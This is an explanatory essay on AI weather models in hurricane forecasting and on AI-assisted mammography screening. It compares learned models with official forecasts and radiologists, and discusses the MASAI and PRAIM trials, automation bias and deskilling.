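The program feeds the result back in to get the state at 12 hours, and repeats this for 20 passes in all to make a five-day forecast. Training works as in the taxi example, with a past state as the input and the state six hours later as the correct answer. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* describes the DeepMind model that ran in 2025. The model's predictions at each pass include temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, along with 16 cyclone measures such as maximum wind speed.

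The past states come mostly from a *reanalysis*. Weather observations have gaps, especially over the oceans and in earlier decades, and a network needs a value at every grid point. To fill the gaps, scientists run a modern physics-based model over past decades and keep correcting it towards what ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites measured at the time. The result is a complete, physically plausible history of the weather. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, goes back to 1940.

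A learned model is fast because it takes steps of six hours instead of a few minutes, and because each step is mostly multiplication and addition of the kind AI chips do best. The heavy computation happens once, in training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, put the speed-up over the best physics-based models at 10,000 to 100,000 times. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its model makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. This makes it quick to run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slight random differences that shows how uncertain the outcome is. DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time for each storm in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026.

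The learned models still depend on the physics-based ones. A physics-based model produced most of their training data, and DeepMind's model starts each forecast from the European Centre's estimate of the current atmosphere.

Learned models can also reproduce errors in the reanalysis data. ERA5 underestimates the intensity of strong hurricanes, partly because its grid is too coarse to resolve the core. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's own learned model made excellent track forecasts in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, and attributes much of the intensity problem to ERA5. DeepMind addressed the problem by adding a second dataset, the recorded positions and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August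 2026) presents a fix for the European model that cut its intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025's storms.

Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question why its model forecasts hurricane intensity so well on such a coarse grid. The grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, and each grid square covers about a hundred times the area of one in a traditional high-resolution model.

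### From model guidance to official forecast

Every six hours, NHC issues a forecast for each active storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the timing works.

In the cycle that begins at 12:00 Universal Time, forecasters first estimate the storm's position and strength from satellite images and, for some storms, readings from aircraft that fly through it. They have to release the official forecast at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American global model, the GFS, is not ready until about 16:00. NHC therefore uses the 06:00 run, which rests on older data, and adjusts it to match the storm's position and strength at 12:00. If that run put the storm 20 nautical miles too far west at 12:00, a program moves the rest of the predicted track about 20 nautical miles east. It adjusts the predicted winds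 in a similar way.

The forecasters compare it with forecasts from other models and from several *consensus aids*, which combine models. The simplest aids take an average. Another, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and adjusts for their known biases. The forecasters also look at NHC's forecast from six hours earlier. They then decide on the storm's position and wind speed at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead and write a discussion of their reasons.

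This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement because no model's output becomes the official forecast until a forecaster adopts it. NHC added DeepMind's model to its guidance in 2025, the first season it used learned weather models in real time.

### Error and skill

After each season NHC compares its forecasts with its best reconstruction of what the storms did. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour track forecasts had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles (99 kilometres).

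Whether that is good depends on how hard the storms were to predict. NHC therefore runs a simple program, CLIPER5, that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms, with no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

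At 48 hours, the baseline error was 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's error was 53.4, so the official forecast's skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72 per cent. A forecast with no error would have a skill of 100 per cent, and one worse than the baseline would have negative skill.

The 2025 Atlantic intensity forecasts show why the baseline matters. The official error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, up from an average of 10.0 over the previous five years, but skill rose slightly, from 39.4 to 40.7 per cent. This is because the baseline error rose even more, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, as so many storms strengthened abruptly.

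### The official forecast against one of its own inputs

To compare models fairly, NHC uses only the forecast times for which all of them were available. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so this comparison leaves those out. The table gives average track errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | E. Pacific, official | E. Pacific, DeepMind |
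|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. The gap looks small when measured by skill, with the model at 78 per cent and NHC at 74 at 48 hours. It is larger when measured by distance, as the model's error was 16 per cent smaller than NHC's at 48 hours and 18 per cent smaller at 72. The model also beat NHC's forecast in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours, and its error was 27 per cent smaller at 96 hours. The five-day figures are the least certain because they come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same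 storm.

NHC's forecasters did better on intensity. They beat DeepMind's model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and the two were about level in the Atlantic. The forecasters were also strong on rapid intensification, which NHC defines as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. One of the scores NHC uses for this is the critical success index:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

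A forecaster who correctly predicts six episodes, misses four and raises two false alarms scores 6/12, or 0.5. For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts scored higher on this index than the models did and correctly predicted more of the episodes. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those three seasons, so the comparison is mostly with older models. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025 but performed poorly at shorter lead times.

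In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that over many storms the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". NHC's own figures for track in 2025 contradict this, but the statement fits the longer record. Over 2023 to 2025, the best single model for Atlantic track was the European Centre's physics-based one, which had about 5 per cent less skill than the official forecast at most lead times. However, DeepMind's model was too new to be included in that comparison.

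The forecasters had the model's help in 2025, so that year's figures do not show how they would have done against it unaided. WUSF (2025), a public broadcaster in Florida, reported that NHC referred to DeepMind's model in many of its forecast discussions. The table therefore compares forecasters using the model with the model alone. On track, the forecasters and the model together did not achieve synergy, a common result in experiments with human-machine teams. They may well have achieved augmentation, but nobody recorded what the forecasters would have predicted without the model.

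In hindsight, NHC forecasters would have had smaller track errors at most lead times if they had simply copied the learned model's forecasts. But before the season they had no way to know which of a dozen models and consensus aids would turn out best. They had also never used the model in a live season, though this excuse was weaker in 2026.

### The 2026 season

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the official forecast, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. On intensity, it was about level with NHC, and HCCA did best. A second season in the lead makes it much less likely that the model's 2025 results were luck. Franklin and Cangialosi both co-wrote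 the *Nature* paper on the model, but track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, which leaves little room for favouritism.

Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that physics-based models early on favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi. Learned models correctly favoured a faster, stronger storm heading for Alabama or the Florida panhandle. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, whereas the European and American physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late, an error that could leave people still preparing to evacuate when the storm arrives.

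This analysis came from HurriLab, a weather company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leaving NHC, and its figures are preliminary. The learned models from the European Centre and the US weather agency NOAA also forecast storm tracks much better than the physics-based ensembles did, but not as well as DeepMind's.

Lowry reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the season through mid-October were still more accurate overall than the official ones. NHC published its full verification of 2025 forecasts on 30 March 2026, so the 2026 verification will probably not appear until spring 2027. It will mostly cover Pacific storms. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms, and only Isaias became a hurricane. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) reports that accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength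 and duration of storms, reached 359.5 across the eastern and central Pacific. The previous record was 318, set in 2018.

### What steadiness costs

NHC's track errors are larger partly because its forecasters avoid following every change in the models. A model's predicted track can swing from one run to the next, and a county that has started an evacuation cannot reverse it every six hours. So forecasters usually move the official track gradually and make a large change only when they are fairly sure the shift is real.

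To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a storm will come ashore 60 miles east of a town. A model issues five forecasts of the landfall point, and a forecaster moves the official forecast halfway towards each new one.

| Forecast | Model, miles east of town | Official, miles east of town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 45 |

The model's landfall point moves 140 miles in total, compared with 65 for the official forecast, but the model's average error is smaller, at 30 miles rather than 39. NHC has no such fixed rule, but any forecaster who holds back from sudden changes will be late when a sudden change is right.

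A forecast with a larger average error can still be more useful to the people who have to act on it. One example is Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026. Its track shifted well to the east in the 72 hours before its closest approach. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any forecast, including NHC's, but at first its predictions jumped around while NHC moved its track steadily east. Franklin, quoted by Local 10, thought the official forecast still settled on the right track faster and with steadier timing.

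The record before DeepMind's model suggests that forecasts can stay consistent from one to the next without losing much accuracy. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were more consistent than all five of the models and consensus aids in NHC's comparison. They were also more accurate than four of them and about as accurate as the fifth. Consistency reduces accuracy more when one model is clearly better than the rest, because forecasters who move towards it slowly give up some of its accuracy.

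A short program could smooth a track by moving the forecast halfway each time, as in the table. Deciding when to stop smoothing is harder to automate, because it may depend on a new aircraft reading or on how long a particular county needs to evacuate.

Forecasters can also improve the data that the models start from. Brad Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes what NHC did when the models predicted different tracks for Imelda, an Atlantic system close to another, Humberto. It sent a research jet around both storms on the same flight, which nobody had done before, to give the models more observations. Official track forecasts tend to be more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because NHC has more observations of those storms.

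### Storms missing from the training data

A season's average errors are weak evidence of how well a model would forecast the storm that matters most, one stronger than any in its training data. The record contains no such storm to test on, so Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data and then tested a model on them.

They used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data. For a second, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms, along with a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether any failure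 came simply from having less data. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures that fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. The versions trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms went wrong at about the point where its training data ended. As a storm approached 988 hectopascals, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already beyond the range of the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

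For Hurricane Lee in 2023, this version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. It did as well as the others on everyday weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

Two more versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms than the version trained without any strong storms. The one without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained model on 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms there. So the network could apply some of what it learned about hurricanes in one ocean to those in another, but it could not apply what it learned from the deep low-pressure storms of higher latitudes, which were in every version's training data but form through different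 physics.

This means a model may still be able to forecast a storm unprecedented in the Atlantic if the Pacific has had one like it. The danger is a storm more extreme than any on record anywhere. Sun and colleagues tested only one older model and one type of extreme weather. They expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but they did not show this.

Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes how Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues tested two newer learned models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on about 200 storms from outside their training periods. Both predicted tracks and landfalls well. Aurora also came close to ERA5's range of intensities, while Pangu-Weather was further off for the strongest storms. But ERA5 underestimates peak winds, so a model can match it and still underestimate a hurricane's intensity.

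The wind patterns were less reliable. In a mature hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward effects of the air's curved motion and the Earth's rotation. Near the centre of the simulated storms, this balance was often off, although the winds looked realistic. Both models also tended to make the storm's inner core too large. Storm surge depends on how the winds are arranged, so a forecast with the right track and top wind speed can still mislead an engineer who uses it to estimate surge. Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in FourCastNet whether or not it had trained on strong storms, so the imbalance probably did not cause their reduced version to fail.

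Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), the model predicted a Category 5 landfall there five days ahead with 80 per cent confidence, when Melissa was still weak. NHC was then forecasting a Category 4 storm, and it gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. But Reinhart shows that at lead times up to four days, the official intensity forecasts for Melissa, which NHC's forecasters made with the help of models, had smaller errors than any of those models.

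Melissa shows that a learned model can predict a very rare storm while it is still weak. But Melissa didn't test whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. It only tied the Atlantic record for landfall intensity and tied for the third-lowest central pressure there, and DeepMind's training data included many Category 5 storms from around the world.

Local 10's *Polo undergoes extreme rapid intensification over the eastern Pacific* (2026) reports that the eastern Pacific produced three Category 5 hurricanes in 2026, tying the basin's record. The third, Polo, comes closest to testing DeepMind's model on a storm outside the historical record. Local 10's *Polo puts on a show over the eastern Pacific* (2026) says that Polo went from a disorganised depression to Category 5 in 42 hours, faster than any other storm on record in the western hemisphere, though Patricia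 reached a higher peak strength in 2015. If the model forecast Polo's growth well in advance, that would be some evidence that it can handle a rate of strengthening beyond the hemisphere's previous record. Its forecasts would have to be verified to find out whether it did.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent learned models on 178 tropical cyclones, including one that uses the same method as DeepMind's hurricane model. The two models set up for operational use improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence against the idea that learned models do well only on ordinary weather. But the study did not remove any storms from the models' training data, so it does not answer Sun and colleagues. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*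 (2026), about a program that generates artificial rainstorms, still treats whether such models can go beyond their training data as an open question. The direct test would be to retrain DeepMind's model without strong storms. Google has released the code, so another group with the data and computing time could try it.

Until someone does, the safeguard is a forecaster who notices that the learned model has gone wrong. Hogsett points out that it is useful to have both physics-based and learned models because they make different kinds of error. If they disagree about a storm of unprecedented strength, that is a warning. But this only works if forecasters take the physics-based model seriously, and in seasons like 2026 they learn not to. After Isaias, a forecaster who sees the models disagree in the same way has good reason to side with the learned model, and will usually be right. The same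 disagreement could occur in a storm stronger than any on record, with the physics-based model correct, and the forecaster might have to decide between them days before any aircraft could measure how strong the storm had become.

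## Breast screening in which software sorts the scans and radiologists decide

Some breast screening programmes have too many scans for their radiologists, so they use software to decide how many radiologists read each one. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists who worked this way found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without software, and did 44 per cent less reading. The method is weakest when the software scores a cancer as low risk, because only one radiologist then reads the scan.

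### Why two radiologists read each scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports about 2.3 million new cases of breast cancer and 0.7 million deaths from it among women worldwide each year, and describes mammography as the only screening test with a proven effect on those deaths.

Screening programmes invite women who have no known cancer, so almost every scan is normal. In southwest Sweden, radiologists find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Radiologists can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman for more tests. The second error, a *false positive*, causes anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy.

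In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. If they disagree, or if both find something suspicious, a consensus process usually settles whether to recall the woman (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings for each additional cancer found. Doing second readings only where they are likely to help would save a lot of work.

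### How the Swedish trial sorted its scans

Kristina Lång of Lund University led the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after radiographers had scanned them. Only 172 women declined to take part. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

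In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without software. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan and whether they could turn on marks that highlight suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues give the breakdown for the first 40,000 or so women in the software group:

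| Score | Share of scans | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Yes | 208 |

The software failed to score the remaining 1 per cent, and those scans went to two radiologists as usual. It also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent of scans as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

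The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they first read each scan without the marks and then turned on any marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reader list.

Transpara's makers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. They also included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed, so the program could learn from their mistakes. At Swedish cancer rates, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year encounters about 25 cancers, so it would take about 400 years to encounter 10,000.

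Radiologists decided which women to recall, and could send a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. They often overruled the software. In the first part of the trial, it flagged 490 women as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom the radiologists recalled in the whole software group.

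### More cancers from fewer readings

Two papers report the full trial's results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up.

| Outcome | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
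| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the software group, or one more for about every 700 women. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9 to 51 per cent more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of false positives was almost the same in both groups, so a larger share of the recalled women in the software group had cancer, 30.5 per cent compared with 25.5 per cent.

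The radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings, a cut of 44 per cent. Nobody timed the readings, but at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save about 970 hours.

Finding more cancers can lead to *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm. A woman who learns she has one may have surgery she doesn't need. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with *in situ* cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Of the 76 additional cancers in the software group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The two groups had equal numbers of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

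Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the software helped find cancers that matter, which is probably right for many of them. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, from 67 to 100. Some of the women with these cancers may have gained little from an earlier diagnosis.

MASAI tested the score, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so its results don't show which of them produced the gain. One radiologist with software, or two for the riskiest scans, did better than two without it. Synergy would also require the combination to beat the software alone, but the trial did not test this because it had no group in which the software decided alone.

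### Interval cancers and the 12 per cent

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists miss some that are visible on the scan. Others are hidden by dense tissue or grow quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and their number is a better test of a screening programme than the number of cancers it finds. If the additional cancers found in the software group would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, that group should have fewer interval cancers.

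There were 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers and colleagues report the ratio between the two rates:

$$\frac{1.55}{1.76} \approx 0.88, \qquad 95\%\ \text{confidence interval } 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The trial's main aim was to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This is a sensible aim when the new method has another advantage, here that it saves work. Lång's team set the margin at 20 per cent, so the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups had to lie entirely below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, and the software group narrowly passed.

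According to the Lancet's press release, which ecancer republished as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the software reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12 per cent. That figure comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The p-value was 0.41, so if the software made no difference, about four trials in ten would show a gap at least this large. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

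The gap is also small in absolute terms. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives it as 0.21 per 1,000 women. If it is real, a programme has to screen

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.21} \approx 4{,}800\ \text{women}$$

with the software to prevent one interval cancer. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.70 fewer per 1,000 to 0.28 more. At the favourable end, the programme prevents one interval cancer for every 1,400 women it screens, and at the unfavourable end it causes an additional one for every 3,600.

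The software group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. By a rough calculation, even a gap as large as that between 43 and 59 would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Sensitivity did improve significantly. It is the share of cancers that screening catches:

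$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent (338/420) in the software group and 73.8 per cent (262/355) in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall, was the same in both groups.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the additional cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, the software group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the control group. Most of the missing 65 are presumably still growing undetected in the control group and will turn up at later screenings, but some may be harmless cancers that would never have turned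 up. Lång's team plans to study the next round of screening, which should help to tell these apart.

### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use the software

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, was much larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, so the study did not test whether one is enough.

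The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged a little over half of the scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list before opening the scan. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. An alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged one of these scans to be clear. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the software. Some read all the scans tagged normal in the Vara program, then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. This moved suspicious scans into the comparison group and made the software group look healthier. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the tag and the pair of readers.

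| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction raises the gain in detection from about 8 per cent to 17.6 per cent, and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The correction is reasonable and held up in several checks, but the size of PRAIM's result depends heavily on a statistical model, whereas anyone can get MASAI's result by dividing the raw counts.

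In situ cancers made up more than half of PRAIM's adjusted gain in cancer detection, a larger share than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM.

The safety net gave 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them. In 204 of those cases, the woman turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the scans that the software had tagged as normal.

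### Trials and programmes in 2026

MASAI's 29 per cent is unusually high. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found that programmes with software detected about as many cancers as conventional double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Many of those studies used old scans, so they could not count cancers that only the software would have found and that no doctor ever followed up. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies and got a ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. In one of them, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD, software alone detected 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, and software with one radiologist detected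 104 per cent as many.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen in which software checked scans only after two people had read them. Among 10,889 women, the software flagged 1,345 whom the routine process had cleared. Radiologists looked at these women's scans again, usually for less than half a minute, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Four of those 11 had already been cleared at arbitration, a further review for doubtful cases. The researchers estimate from a simulation that combining this check with fewer second readings could cut reading by up to 31 per cent.

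Google's software did well on past British mammograms but flagged too many women for recall on current ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 past mammograms it had higher sensitivity than the first human reader and flagged a quarter of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. The team then ran it on current scans in London without letting it affect patients' care. O'Hare writes in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that in the first two weeks it would have recalled more women than the human readers did, and more than the study's target. The researchers adjusted its threshold, but its recall rate stayed above the human one. The current scans differed from those the team had used to set the threshold. A clinic that installs such software therefore needs someone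 to check its recall rate from the first day and again whenever the X-ray equipment changes.

A newer use of software is to choose which women get a better scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial published in December 2026. The women in the trial had clear mammograms, but software rated them as high risk. Among those who had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The software is used only to add a test, so a woman with a low score is no worse off than before.

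Some screening programmes are adopting software before researchers have answered every question about it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have started to use it, and de Vries and colleagues report that a Danish region has reduced reading by a third. Britain is preparing a larger trial, EDITH, which will compare several programs at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

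### When the software's suggestion is wrong

All these arrangements except full automation rely on radiologists to notice the software's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this. They asked 27 of them to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each scan came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

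| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at everyday results could not tell which of its radiologists would catch a wrong suggestion.

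The danger is probably smaller in a clinic than in the experiment, where nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answers. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still correctly recall her.

Radiologists can also overrule the software when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past scans from 50,000 British women and replaced the second human reader with Google's software. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the doubtful cases. They overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had recalled, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers were found only at the next screening. The first reader and the software together flagged 32.4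 per cent of the interval cancers, but only 8.8 per cent remained flagged after arbitration.

The arbitrators had some good reasons for overruling the software. Their job is to remove false alarms, and they removed a great many. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases that the researchers could check, the software had marked the wrong place, but in 24 it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. Experiments in other fields also find that experts give too little weight to a machine's predictions. A radiologist who sees both correct and incorrect marks every day has no easy way to tell them apart.

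### When the software is no longer there

A radiologist who relies on software for years may also become worse at reading scans without it. The best-known evidence on this deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible polyps on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps.

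Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software's help. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

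All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners, and it was large enough to matter to patients. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said that the total number of colonoscopies had almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could explain the fall.

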